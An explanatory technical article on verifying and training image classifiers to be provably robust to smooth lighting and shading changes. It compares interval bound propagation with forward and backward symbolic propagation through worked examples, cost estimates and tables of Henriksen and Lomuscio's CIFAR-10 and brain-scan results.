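*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calculates how fast the error grows in a simple case, a network of random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. With n neurons per layer and an initial radius of 1, the best box around the true output has a radius of about √(2n/π), however many layers there are. IBP draws a new box after every layer, so after k layers its radius is about (√(2n/π))^k. For 100 neurons and three layers, the best box has a radius of about 8, and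 IBP's box has a radius of about 508.

IBP bounds can grow even when the true values shrink. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study networks that process long sequences by updating an internal state. In one example, each update rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15%, then adds a small bounded input. The true state stays bounded, but each update multiplies the radius of the IBP box by 1.2 before the new input widens it further, so the bounds diverge. They also show that updates with no negative weights avoid this problem, because their weights cannot cancel.

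Mao and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio they call tightness, the radius of the best possible box divided by the radius of the IBP box. A value of 1 means that the IBP box is the best possible one. For two linear layers with random weights, tightness falls in proportion to one over the square root of the width. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the best possible one. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. In their experiments, ReLU networks with random weights followed the same trends.

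Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, study the absolute width of the intervals instead. Under Xavier initialisation, a common rule for choosing random starting weights, a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the average width by √n/4. This factor is about 45 for the largest layer in their experiments, which has 32,768 inputs. They propose smaller starting weights that keep the factor at 1, which makes early training more stable. However, Mao and colleagues point out that scaling the weights down shrinks the true range by the same factor as the intervals, so tightness does not improve.

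### How training shrinks the looseness

The IBP limits depend on the weights in a way that gradient-based training can use, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains. Training can therefore reduce the looseness directly, and for pixelwise noise it does so to a remarkable degree. Mao and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained against noise of 2 and 8 steps. With adversarial training, tightness was 0.001 and 0.007. With IBP training it was 0.803 and 0.977. (They computed these values for very small perturbations, where no ReLU switches on or off.)

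IBP is a fairly good verifier for networks trained with it, though a poor one for ordinary networks. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with IBP alone and with a much slower solver that aims for exact answers. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 8 steps, IBP failed to certify 68.44% of test images and the solver 67.96%. The gap was larger at 2 steps, 55.88% against 49.98%.

This adaptation restricts what the network can compute. For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues show that IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that their contributions never cancel. If the product of the two layers is a 10 × 10 matrix and no weights are zero, the signs of the 19 entries in one row and one column determine the signs of the other 81. Shi and colleagues find that IBP training also favours ReLUs that are always off, because these have tight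 bounds, but too many of them leave the network with little capacity. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that non-invertibility, where different inputs lead to the same output, can make imprecise interval bounds unavoidable.

IBP can also be loose for bias fields even when it is tight in Mao and colleagues' sense, because their ratio compares IBP with the best box for pixelwise noise, not with the range under a smooth field. If a neuron has weights w on the pixels, a brightness shift a changes its input by a·Σw, but IBP allows a change of up to ε·Σ|w|. The two agree only if all the weights have the same sign, and such a neuron responds as strongly as possible to brightness. An edge detector's weights sum to zero, so a brightness shift does not affect it, but IBP treats it as no more stable than a same-sign neuron with equal Σ|w|. IBP training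 can reduce Σ|w| only by making the neuron less sensitive to its pixels, which also weakens its response to real edges.

In the two-pixel example, one such solution is a network whose margin is 0.2 − ReLU(0.9 − p₁ − p₂). It gives the same margin as the original network on every shifted version of the image, and IBP finds the exact range of [0.1, 0.2]. But the new network has no edge detector. It has also become robust to the pixelwise noise that broke the original, so its margin is 0.2 instead of 0 when both pixels are 0.5. A large classifier would need similar changes without losing the features that distinguish classes. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that IBP-based training deteriorated quickly as the bias fields grew stronger.

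## Symbolic interval propagation on a bias field

Symbolic interval propagation keeps two linear functions of the bias field's coefficients for each neuron, where IBP keeps two numbers. When a later layer subtracts one neuron from another, their shared terms can cancel. Forward propagation, which Henriksen and Lomuscio call standard symbolic interval propagation (SSIP), works from the coefficients to the class scores. Backward propagation, or reversed symbolic interval propagation (RSIP), starts from a margin and works back to the coefficients.

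### Forward propagation

Let a be the list of coefficients, and suppose that each neuron in a layer lies between a lower function L(a) and an upper function U(a), both linear. For the next linear layer, forward propagation computes

L' = W₊L + W₋U + b and U' = W₊U + W₋L + b.

This is the IBP rule with functions in place of numbers. The transform layer makes every pixel an exact linear function of the coefficients, so L and U start equal and stay equal until the first ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative.

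Each ReLU needs a numerical range for its input, because the right way to bound it depends on whether that input can change sign. Finding the range of a linear function over a box is easy. If the coefficient a_t can move by up to r_t around a central value m_t, the smallest value of c_0 + Σ c_t a_t is

c_0 + Σ c_t m_t − Σ |c_t| r_t,

and the largest value has a plus sign before the last sum. This step is known as concretisation. For a third-order multiplicative field, r_t is ε for the constant term and ε/15 for the other 15 coefficients. Forward propagation concretises at every ReLU layer, which adds little computation because the functions already depend only on the coefficients.

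We call the resulting limits l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU leaves both functions unchanged. If u is at most 0, both functions become zero. Neither case introduces any error. An unstable ReLU, for which l is negative and u is positive, is harder to handle.

### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

The graph of a ReLU bends at zero, so symbolic methods enclose an unstable ReLU between one line above it and one below.

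The best upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The graph is convex, so it never rises above this line. Any other valid upper line must be at least as high at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between. The gap between the line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l).

Any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line, since λz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. No single slope is the most accurate for every input, because a slope of 0 is exact for negative inputs and a slope of 1 is exact for positive ones.

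One common rule sets λ to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier VeriNet, described in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, uses this rule. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) instead sets λ to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. This adaptive rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is λl²/2 on the negative side and (1 − λ)u²/2 on the positive side. The total area is linear in λ, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. On two large networks, certified radii were 19–26% larger with the adaptive rule than with parallel lines.

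A third option is to give the lower line a slope of 0 for every unstable ReLU. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) note in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that this makes the symbolic bounds provably tighter than IBP's. IBP in effect bounds an unstable ReLU between the constants 0 and u. The slope-0 rule keeps the lower bound of 0 but replaces the constant u with the sloping upper line, which is never higher than u.

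### The two-pixel network

The two-pixel network from the discussion of IBP has a brightness shift a between −0.1 and 0.1. Forward propagation first writes the inputs of its three hidden units as functions of a:

- h₁ = ReLU(0.5 + 2a)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.1 + 2a)
- h₃ = ReLU(0.2)

The edge detector h₃ is exactly 0.2. The input of h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so h₁ is stable and equals 0.5 + 2a. The input of h₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ is unstable. Its upper line has a slope of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and equals 0.75(0.1 + 2a + 0.1) = 0.15 + 1.5a.

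The margin is h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 0.4. Because it subtracts h₂, its lower bound uses the upper line of h₂:

margin ≥ (0.5 + 2a) − (0.15 + 1.5a) + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.15 + 0.5a ≥ 0.10.

The bound is positive, so no allowed shift can change the prediction. IBP's lower bound was −0.4, or −0.2 with the first two layers merged.

The upper bound on the margin uses the lower line of h₂. Since 0.3 is larger than 0.1, the adaptive rule sets the slope to 1, so h₂ is at least 0.1 + 2a. The a terms then cancel, and the margin is at most 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. The true range is [0.1, 0.2], so both bounds are exact.

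The bound is exact only by luck, because the margin happens to be smallest at a = −0.1, where the upper line touches the ReLU. At a = −0.05, where h₂ switches on, the upper line is 0.075 too high, and the lower function for the margin gives 0.125 although the true margin is 0.2.

A margin that adds h₂ can have its minimum at the switching point instead. Take the altered margin h₂ − 0.5h₁ + h₃ + 0.02, whose true minimum is 0.02 at a = −0.05. Its lower bound depends on the lower slope chosen for h₂:

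| Lower slope for h₂ | Upper bound on the original margin (true maximum 0.2) | Lower bound on the altered margin (true minimum 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 (parallel lines) | 0.275 | −0.005 |
| 1 (adaptive rule) | 0.2 | −0.03 |

A slope of 0.5 certifies the altered margin, but none of the three common rules does. The same slope gives a poor upper bound on the original margin, so the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded.

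The example is also unusually easy because it has only one coefficient, a. Every unit in the first hidden layer reaches its smallest and largest input at the two ends of the interval for a, so all the upper lines are exact at the same two shifts. A box of 16 coefficients has 65,536 corners, and different units generally reach their extremes at different corners, so there is usually no single field at which all the upper lines are exact.

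### Backward propagation

Backward propagation writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons and then removes one layer at a time. For a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the preceding linear layer and collects the terms. Repeating this down to the transform layer gives a linear function of the coefficients, which it concretises once.

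Suppose the current lower bound on the margin contains the term w·ReLU(z). If w is positive, the term becomes wλz. If w is negative, it becomes w·u(z − l)/(u − l). An upper bound swaps these two replacements.

Zhang and colleagues call their version of this method CROWN. Another version is DeepPoly, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes as one of the most widely used certifiers of its kind. Both bound each ReLU between two lines and substitute these bounds backwards through the network.

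Forward and backward propagation give the same bounds for the two-pixel network, which has one hidden layer. The backward method can do better in deeper networks because it collects terms before it applies the lines. Suppose a second hidden layer contains g₁ = ReLU(h₂ + 0.5) and g₂ = ReLU(h₂ + 0.3). Both units are always on, so g₁ − g₂ is always 0.2.

With a lower slope of 1, forward propagation has already enclosed h₂ between 0.1 + 2a and 0.15 + 1.5a. To find the smallest value of g₁ − g₂, it combines the lower function of g₁ with the upper function of g₂:

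(0.6 + 2a) − (0.45 + 1.5a) = 0.15 + 0.5a ≥ 0.1.

The corresponding upper bound is 0.3. IBP gives [−0.1, 0.5]. Backward propagation gets exactly 0.2 because it first writes the difference as (h₂ + 0.5) − (h₂ + 0.3), in which h₂ cancels. Forward propagation therefore tracks how each neuron depends on the coefficients, but not how two neurons depend on the same unstable ReLU.

The backward method needs l and u for each unstable ReLU before it can draw the lines. In its pure form, it finds them with a separate backward substitution from every such ReLU, one layer after another, which quickly becomes impractical. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. On a larger network, verifying one image took about half an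 hour on a CPU.

Hybrid methods find the inner ranges with less computation and use backward propagation only for the margins. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues use IBP for the inner ranges and call the combination CROWN-IBP. Henriksen and Lomuscio call it RSIP-IBP. Their own method, RSIP-SSIP, uses forward symbolic propagation for the inner ranges instead.

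### Where error enters in larger networks

If every ReLU is stable over the coefficient box, the whole network is a linear function on that box. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio) points out that symbolic bounds are then exact. IBP can still be very loose. The relative advantage of symbolic bounds should therefore be largest when the radius is small enough to leave most ReLUs stable.

Every unstable ReLU can add error. With bias fields, the first unstable ReLUs may be in the clipping layer. The errors compound because an overestimated range can make a stable ReLU in a later layer look unstable, and can raise the upper line of an unstable one. Forward propagation also loses the cancellations between neurons that share an unstable ReLU.

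*Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, by Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, shows how quickly this happens on the verification contest's bias-field network, which has eight layers and about 45,000 neurons. Backward propagation alone certified all 72 test cases at ε = 0.001, but none at ε = 0.01 or at the contest's radius of 0.06. A slower search over subcases certified 68 of the 72 at ε = 0.01, so most of the failures at that radius came from loose bounds rather than fragile predictions.

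Symbolic bounds are much tighter than IBP on a network like the two-pixel one, but a single pass may still fail to certify an ordinary-sized network at a radius that allows only mild shading. Splitting the coefficient box into smaller boxes or using the bounds during training can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs.

### Why a small number of coefficients matters

The computation that forward propagation needs depends on the number of inputs. Let F be the computation in one ordinary pass through the network, n_i the number of inputs, and n_b the number of output bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio's theorem puts the computation for one evaluation of the RSIP-SSIP loss at

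O((n_b + 2n_i + 3)F).

The terms have a simple origin:

- Forward propagation stores two functions for each neuron, and each function has n_i coefficients and a constant. Passing one of these numbers through the network takes about as much work as an ordinary pass, so this part takes 2(n_i + 1) passes.
- Backward propagation takes about one pass for each output bound, or n_b passes.
- The ordinary training loss requires one more pass on the unperturbed image.

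The total is n_b + 2n_i + 2 + 1 passes. The theorem leaves out concretisation, which usually takes much less computation than the layers. It also ignores constant factors, as O-notation does, so the totals are useful mainly for comparing methods.

A third-order multiplicative field has 16 coefficients, so with ten output bounds the total is 10 + 32 + 3 = 45 passes. If the inputs were instead the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the total would be 10 + 6,144 + 3 = 6,157 passes.

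| Method | Passes with 16 coefficients | Passes with 3,072 pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| RSIP-IBP | about 13 | about 13 |
| RSIP-SSIP | about 45 | about 6,157 |
| Pure RSIP | up to tens of thousands | up to tens of thousands |

The RSIP-IBP figure counts IBP as two passes. The pure RSIP figure is for a network like Henriksen and Lomuscio's medium-sized CIFAR-10 classifier, which has about 62,000 ReLUs. The pure RSIP figure is an upper estimate because a substitution from an early layer crosses only part of the network and stable ReLUs need no further bounds.

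Xu and colleagues explain that computation grows with the number of perturbed inputs in forward propagation and with the number of outputs in backward propagation. An image classifier normally has far more inputs than classes, so they use RSIP-IBP for training. They suggest forward propagation for networks with far more outputs than inputs, such as one that generates images from a short list of numbers. The transform layer brings a classifier closer to that case, with 16 inputs and ten classes.

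Memory use also grows with the number of variables. Storing two functions of 16 coefficients takes 34 numbers per neuron, or about 2.1 million numbers for 62,000 ReLUs. At four bytes each, this is about 8 MB per image. Functions of 3,072 inputs would take about 1.5 GB per image, and training has to store the functions for a whole batch to compute gradients.

The advantage shrinks as the field becomes more flexible. Using both a multiplicative and an additive third-order field gives 32 inputs and 77 passes. A fifth-order multiplicative field has 36 coefficients and needs 85 passes, and an 8 × 8 grid of spline coefficients needs 141. These numbers are still far below 6,157, so moderately finer fields seem feasible. (On the medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, the measured slowdown for the third-order field was only eight to nine times ordinary training.)

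Xu and colleagues' loss fusion treats the loss itself as the network's only output, which reduces n_b to 1. This helps greatly with hundreds of classes, but for ten classes and a third-order bias field it would lower the total only from 45 to 36, because forward propagation accounts for most of the computation.

### Keeping the better of two bounds

Symbolic bounds can be looser than IBP's at some neurons. In the two-pixel network, the lower line of slope 1 gives h₂ ≥ 0.1 + 2a, which concretises to a lower limit of −0.1. IBP gives a tighter limit of 0, since the output of a ReLU is never negative.

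The difference can affect later layers. Suppose the next layer contains the unit ReLU(h₂ + 0.05). IBP gives a lower bound of 0.05 on its input, so the unit is stable. The symbolic limit allows an input of −0.05, which makes the unit look unstable and adds an unnecessary pair of lines. For the edge detector h₃, however, the symbolic range is tighter than the IBP range.

Both methods are sound, so the true value lies in the overlap of their ranges. ROBNET, the program in which Henriksen and Lomuscio implement their training methods, runs IBP and then forward symbolic propagation. At each neuron, it keeps the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. The IBP step adds about two passes, which are not included in the theorem's count.

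Keeping both is especially useful for networks trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues verified such a network on CIFAR-10 against pixelwise noise of 8 steps. IBP failed to certify 70.10% of the images, and its average lower bound on the margin was about 2.1. Forward symbolic propagation with adaptive slopes certified no images, with an average bound of about −246,000. When it used a slope of 0 for every unstable ReLU, it failed on 70.05%.

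Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with pure backward propagation. On an IBP-trained MNIST network with noise of radius 0.3, CROWN failed to certify 65.26% of test images, while IBP failed on 10.68%. The slope rule causes this, not symbolic propagation in general. IBP training adjusts the weights to work well with a constant lower line, and a line of slope 1 can fall far below it.

A slope of 0 is not the best choice for every network. Lyu and colleagues found that adaptive slopes usually gave tighter bounds on a normally trained MNIST network. More than 95% of the ReLUs in a normally trained network were unstable, whereas most of those in an IBP-trained network were always off. A ReLU that is always off has the same bounds under every method, so the symbolic method could do little to tighten the bounds on the IBP-trained network, even with a slope of 0.

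### Tighter inner bounds can loosen the final bound

Combining IBP with forward propagation gives each inner neuron a range that lies within its IBP range. This does not guarantee a tighter bound on the margin, because that bound also depends on the lower slopes, which a tighter range can make worse. Henriksen and Lomuscio, however, state that the combination is guaranteed to give tighter bounds than either method alone, and that RSIP-SSIP therefore always certifies better than RSIP-IBP.

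Suppose IBP bounds the input z of a ReLU between −1 and 0.9. Since 0.9 is smaller than 1, the adaptive rule uses the lower line 0. If symbolic propagation tightens the range to [−0.8, 0.9], the rule switches to the lower line z, because 0.9 is larger than 0.8. For a margin of ReLU(z) + 0.5, the original range gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is exact. The tighter range gives −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, which no longer certifies that the margin is positive.

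The upper line does improve, dropping from 0.47 to 0.42 at z = 0, which helps any margin that subtracts this ReLU. The net effect on a real margin depends on the weights of thousands of such units. Parallel lines have the same weakness in a milder form. Tightening the range raises their slope from 0.47 to 0.53, which loosens the lower bound at z = −0.8 from −0.38 to −0.42.

The guarantee holds if the lower slope is fixed in advance. Tightening the range then lowers the upper line over the remaining range and leaves the lower line unchanged. If the ReLU becomes stable, both lines become exact instead. For a slope of 0, Lyu and colleagues prove that forward propagation and RSIP-IBP are both at least as tight as IBP, that RSIP-SSIP is at least as tight as either, and that pure RSIP is at least as tight as RSIP-SSIP.

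The paper on bias-field training does not name a slope rule. ROBNET builds on the code of VeriNet, and Henriksen and Lomuscio describe parallel lines for VeriNet and the adaptive rule for backward propagation in DEEPSPLIT. If ROBNET uses either rule, its guarantee does not always hold. It probably holds for most images, because the inner ranges from IBP are usually far too wide on a bias field, but it is most likely to fail for a network trained with IBP. This matters for the comparison of training methods because Henriksen and Lomuscio verify both kinds of network with RSIP-SSIP.

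A verifier can restore the guarantee by computing the margin bound twice, once with the IBP ranges and once with the combined ranges, and keeping the higher result. Both bounds are sound, so the higher one is too. With ten output bounds, this takes about ten more passes, which is practical when verifying a trained network.

### Zonotopes and newer symbolic methods

Some forward methods can cancel the error from an unstable ReLU that two neurons share. VeriNet does this by storing one linear function per neuron and a separate error term for each earlier unstable ReLU. In the two-pixel network, it would write h₂ as 0.075 + 1.5a + e, where e is an unknown number between 0 and 0.075. Both a and e then cancel in g₁ − g₂, which is exactly 0.2. For the original margin, this method gives [0.1, 0.275].

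The set of values such formulas describe is a zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments in different directions. Zonotopes retain more dependencies than a pair of functions does, but each unstable ReLU adds another term. In a network with tens of thousands of ReLUs, the later layers may have thousands of error terms even though the bias field has only 16 coefficients, which removes much of the benefit of a small input.

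*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compared these approaches on six networks. On the network with the widest layers, with input intervals 0.02 wide, interval arithmetic gave output intervals about 1,089 wide. Separate lower and upper functions with a lower slope of 0 reduced this to 124, and a single function with a new variable for each unstable ReLU reduced it to 1.2. These results suggest that forward propagation with two functions gives much looser bounds than the single-function method. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because an affine version that should be algebraically almost the same as the single-function method gave 9.35. The gap may also be different for bias fields, since all of these tests perturbed the network's inputs independently.

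The method of Kouvaros and colleagues makes backward propagation faster. It pauses during a backward substitution and inserts the functions from an earlier forward pass. If these functions already prove that a ReLU is stable, the method stops the substitution for that ReLU. The final bounds do not change. On large networks with brightness changes, this reduced running time by up to about 40%. On the bias-field network, it reduced running time by 16% at ε = 0.001 but increased it by 10% at ε = 0.06, where too few ReLUs were stable for the checks to save time overall.

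A third line of work tightens the bounds. Some verifiers adjust the lower slopes by gradient descent, which could find the slope of 0.5 that certifies the altered two-pixel margin. Others bound several ReLUs jointly, which rules out combinations of outputs that cannot occur together. Both approaches need more computation than a single symbolic pass, so they suit verification better than training.

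## Training with interval or symbolic bounds: method, accuracy and cost

Henriksen and Lomuscio trained networks with RSIP-IBP and RSIP-SSIP, which differ only in how they find the ranges of the inner neurons. Under weak bias fields, the two methods produced networks of similar quality. Under the strongest fields, the RSIP-SSIP networks had much higher accuracy and certified accuracy. Each training epoch took 1.4 to 4.7 times as long with RSIP-SSIP as with RSIP-IBP.

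### The robust loss

Both methods train the classifier weights to keep the worst-case loss over the coefficient box A low on average across the training images. Computing the worst-case loss exactly is usually infeasible, so they minimise an upper bound on it.

For the robust part of training, ROBNET uses a hinge loss. It is zero if the correct class beats a wrong class, and otherwise equals the amount by which the wrong class is ahead:

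L_rob = Σ over j ≠ y of max over a in A of max(0, N_x(a)_j − N_x(a)_y).

Here y is the correct class of the image x, and N_x is the classifier with the transform layer for x in front. Each wrong class j has its own maximum, so the worst field may differ from class to class. If the backward pass gives a lower bound m_j on the margin against class j, the term for that class is at most max(0, −m_j). With lower bounds of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 against three wrong classes, the bound on the robust loss is 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

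### One training step

For each image in a batch, ROBNET does the following:

1. It builds the image's transform layer and places it, followed by the clipping layer, in front of the classifier.
2. It finds a range for the input of every ReLU. RSIP-IBP uses IBP for this. RSIP-SSIP runs both IBP and forward symbolic propagation and keeps the tighter limits.
3. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines and propagates the margins backward to the coefficients, which gives the lower bounds m_j.
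4. It adds up the hinge terms, multiplies the sum by a loss weight α, and adds the cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed image. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability.
5. It adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the total.

The gradient in the last step passes through the backward bounds and the inner ranges, so the optimiser can reduce the loss by raising the margins themselves or by changing the weights to tighten the bounds.

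RSIP-IBP is much tighter than pure IBP. On the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, it gives the exact lower bound of 0.10 on the margin, as do the fully symbolic methods. It matches them because the network has only one hidden layer and IBP happens to find the correct range for its one unstable unit.

The two methods can differ once there is a second hidden layer. Suppose that the network continues with a unit g = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.2) and that its margin is 0.25 − g. The input of g always lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so the margin never falls below 0.05 and the network is robust. With the adaptive slope rule, the three methods give these results:

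| Method | Range for the input of g | Lower bound on the margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure IBP | [−0.2, 0.5] | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| RSIP-IBP | [−0.2, 0.5] | −0.036 | 0.036 |
| RSIP-SSIP | [0.1, 0.2] | 0.05 | 0 |

IBP does not account for the cancellation between h₁ and h₂, so its bounds make g appear unstable. RSIP-IBP then has to bound g from above with a line high enough to make the final bound negative. Training therefore penalises the network for a weakness it does not have, and the optimiser will change the weights to remove that penalty. A network with tens of thousands of ReLUs may produce a great many such false penalties.

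### Choices in the loss

The hinge loss is zero for an image once the bounds prove it safe, even by a narrow margin. ROBNET also skips the robust loss for any image that the network misclassifies without a bias field. No proof can succeed on such an image, so cross-entropy is used to correct the prediction first. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that both choices improved training.

Skipping misclassified images may have a drawback. The robust loss on a difficult image drops to zero as soon as the network misclassifies it, so only cross-entropy penalizes the error. The gradient does not reflect this sudden drop, so the problem may be small in practice. The paper reports no separate results for the two choices.

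The original version of RSIP-IBP, by Zhang and colleagues, applies cross-entropy to the lower bounds on the margins. That loss keeps falling as the bounds increase, even after a proof has succeeded. Another difference is that, for most target radii, they gradually replace the backward bound with the pure IBP bound as the radius grows during training, because they found that linear bounds can over-regularise a network at large radii, making its weights too small for it to classify well. At the smallest CIFAR-10 radius, they keep the backward bound throughout.

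Henriksen and Lomuscio describe no such replacement, so their RSIP-IBP is a variant of the original. The omission is probably reasonable for bias fields, because pure IBP treats a brightness shift as pixelwise noise of the same radius, and networks can withstand only a little of that noise. The best CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 23.2% for noise of 16 steps on the 8-bit scale. A strong bias field changes many pixels by far more than 16 steps.

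### The training schedule

Training takes 400 epochs in three phases. In the first 200, the network learns from cross-entropy alone. Over the next 100, the robust loss is active and the radius rises evenly from zero to its target. The last 100 epochs fine-tune the network at the full radius with smaller steps. (The paper lists the same learning rate twice in this last phase, which is probably a misprint.)

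Increasing the radius gradually is important because even IBP is exact at radius zero. Starting at the full radius would make the bounds too loose for the loss to guide the optimiser well.

The long first phase may put RSIP-IBP at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that IBP bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, which makes the start of certified training difficult and decisive. In their CIFAR-10 runs, they used ordinary training for only 5–10% of the epochs. Their main runs lasted 3,200 epochs, with the radius growing over 1,600 of them. It is not known whether a shorter first phase or a slower increase in the radius would help RSIP-IBP on bias fields, but certified training on pixelwise noise has often been sensitive to such settings.

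### What the experiments found

The experiments apply third-order multiplicative fields to CIFAR-10 images to model changes in lighting, and to 7,023 brain-scan slices to model scanner shading. The brain-scan networks classify each slice as showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. Henriksen and Lomuscio trained a separate network for each radius and verified all networks with RSIP-SSIP, regardless of training method.

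The CIFAR-10 networks have about 6,000 ReLUs (small), 62,000 (medium) and 230,000 (large). The brain-scan network has 311,000. Each cell below gives test accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The CIFAR-10 results are for a loss weight of 1.

| Network | Radius | Ordinary training | RSIP-IBP | RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium | 1 | 82.9 / 65.7 | 78.1 / 77.8 | 81.6 / 81.3 |
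| | 5 | 82.9 / 41.2 | 72.1 / 71.3 | 81.0 / 78.5 |
| | 10 | 82.9 / 5.7 | 66.8 / 64.9 | 79.6 / 75.1 |
| | 20 | 82.9 / 0.0 | 54.8 / 49.6 | 78.7 / 70.2 |
| | 40 | 82.9 / 0.0 | 46.3 / 35.2 | 76.6 / 62.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 40 | 75.6 / 9.45 | 51.2 / 41.2 | 72.5 / 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 40 | 85.9 / 0.0 | 44.8 / 34.3 | 79.2 / 65.9 |
| Brain scans | 1 | 97.8 / 97.7 | 98.2 / 98.1 | 97.6 / 97.5 |
| | 5 | 97.8 / 89.2 | 97.1 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 96.6 |
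| | 10 | 97.8 / 17.4 | 97.2 / 92.1 | 97.9 / 96.1 |
| | 20 | 97.8 / 1.4 | 95.3 / 71.2 | 98.0 / 94.0 |
| | 40 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 87.4 / 44.3 | 97.4 / 96.6 |

At radius 1, the methods are close. RSIP-SSIP is 3.5 percentage points ahead in certified accuracy on the medium CIFAR-10 network, and RSIP-IBP is 0.6 points ahead on brain scans. The brain-scan result at this radius is weak evidence about training, because the ordinary network already has a certified accuracy of 97.7%.

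The gap in certified accuracy between RSIP-IBP and RSIP-SSIP widens quickly as the fields become stronger. At radius 40, certified accuracy on the medium CIFAR-10 network is 35.2% with RSIP-IBP and 62.9% with RSIP-SSIP. On brain scans, the figures are 44.3% and 96.6%.

One sentence in the paper's summary of the experiments says the reverse, that RSIP-IBP generally outperformed RSIP-SSIP. This must be a slip, since it contradicts the tables and the surrounding sentences. In UKRI Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen presents his paper* (2023), a news item from a doctoral training centre, Henriksen also describes the networks trained with the new approach as more robust.

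From the small network to the large one, certified accuracy at radius 40 rises from 56.4% to 65.9% with RSIP-SSIP but falls from 41.2% to 34.3% with RSIP-IBP. For pixelwise noise, Zhang and colleagues got their best results from the largest of these three architectures with both IBP and RSIP-IBP. The drop with RSIP-IBP on bias fields fits the explanation that IBP's inner ranges become too wide to guide the training of larger networks. Training settings that suited the larger networks poorly could also explain it.

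The zeros for ordinary training mean only that one pass of RSIP-SSIP did not prove any image robust. Symbolic bounds are often very loose on ordinary networks, so the zeros are not evidence that every image has a harmful bias field.

### The radius has no stated unit

The paper gives no unit for the radii of 1 to 40, but they are most likely percentages. They cannot be values of ε itself, because at ε = 1 the box would include a field that turns every image black. A network gives every black image the same label, so certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 10%, but the paper reports 81.3% at radius 1.

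The unit does not affect how the methods compare, but it does affect how useful a certificate at radius 40 is in practice. The strongest fields can change brightness by up to 80% if the unit is percent, but only by up to about 31% if it is 8-bit steps.

### What "31% higher" means

Henriksen and Lomuscio report in their abstract that RSIP-SSIP achieved up to 31% higher certified robustness. This figure comes from the medium CIFAR-10 network at radius 40, where they tried five loss weights from 0.25 to 4. At its best weight, 4, RSIP-SSIP certified 66.1% of images, while RSIP-IBP certified 35.2% at its best weight, 1. The difference is 30.9 percentage points, or 88% more images in relative terms.

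Choosing the best weight for each method is fairer than using one weight for both. At a shared weight of 4, the gap would have been 35.5 points, because RSIP-IBP dropped to 30.6%. The comparison may still understate RSIP-SSIP, whose certified accuracy rose with each increase in weight from 0.25 to 4 while its test accuracy stayed near 77%. A weight above 4 might have been better.

"Up to" is not quite accurate, because the paper also reports larger gaps of 31.6 points on the large CIFAR-10 network and 52.3 points on brain scans, both at radius 40.

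### Lost accuracy and lost proofs

Certified accuracy can fall because the network misclassifies more images or because the verifier proves robustness for a smaller share of the correctly classified ones. Dividing certified accuracy by test accuracy gives this share, which separates the two effects.

| Network and radius | Correct images proved safe, RSIP-IBP | Correct images proved safe, RSIP-SSIP |
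|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium, 10 | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, medium, 20 | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, medium, 40 | 76.0% | 82.1% |
| Brain scans, 20 | 74.7% | 95.9% |
| Brain scans, 40 | 50.7% | 99.2% |

On CIFAR-10, RSIP-IBP mainly loses accuracy. At radii 10 and 20, its networks are slightly easier to certify on the images they classify correctly, but they classify far fewer correctly. False penalties would tend to cause this, because shrinking IBP's ranges also weakens the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

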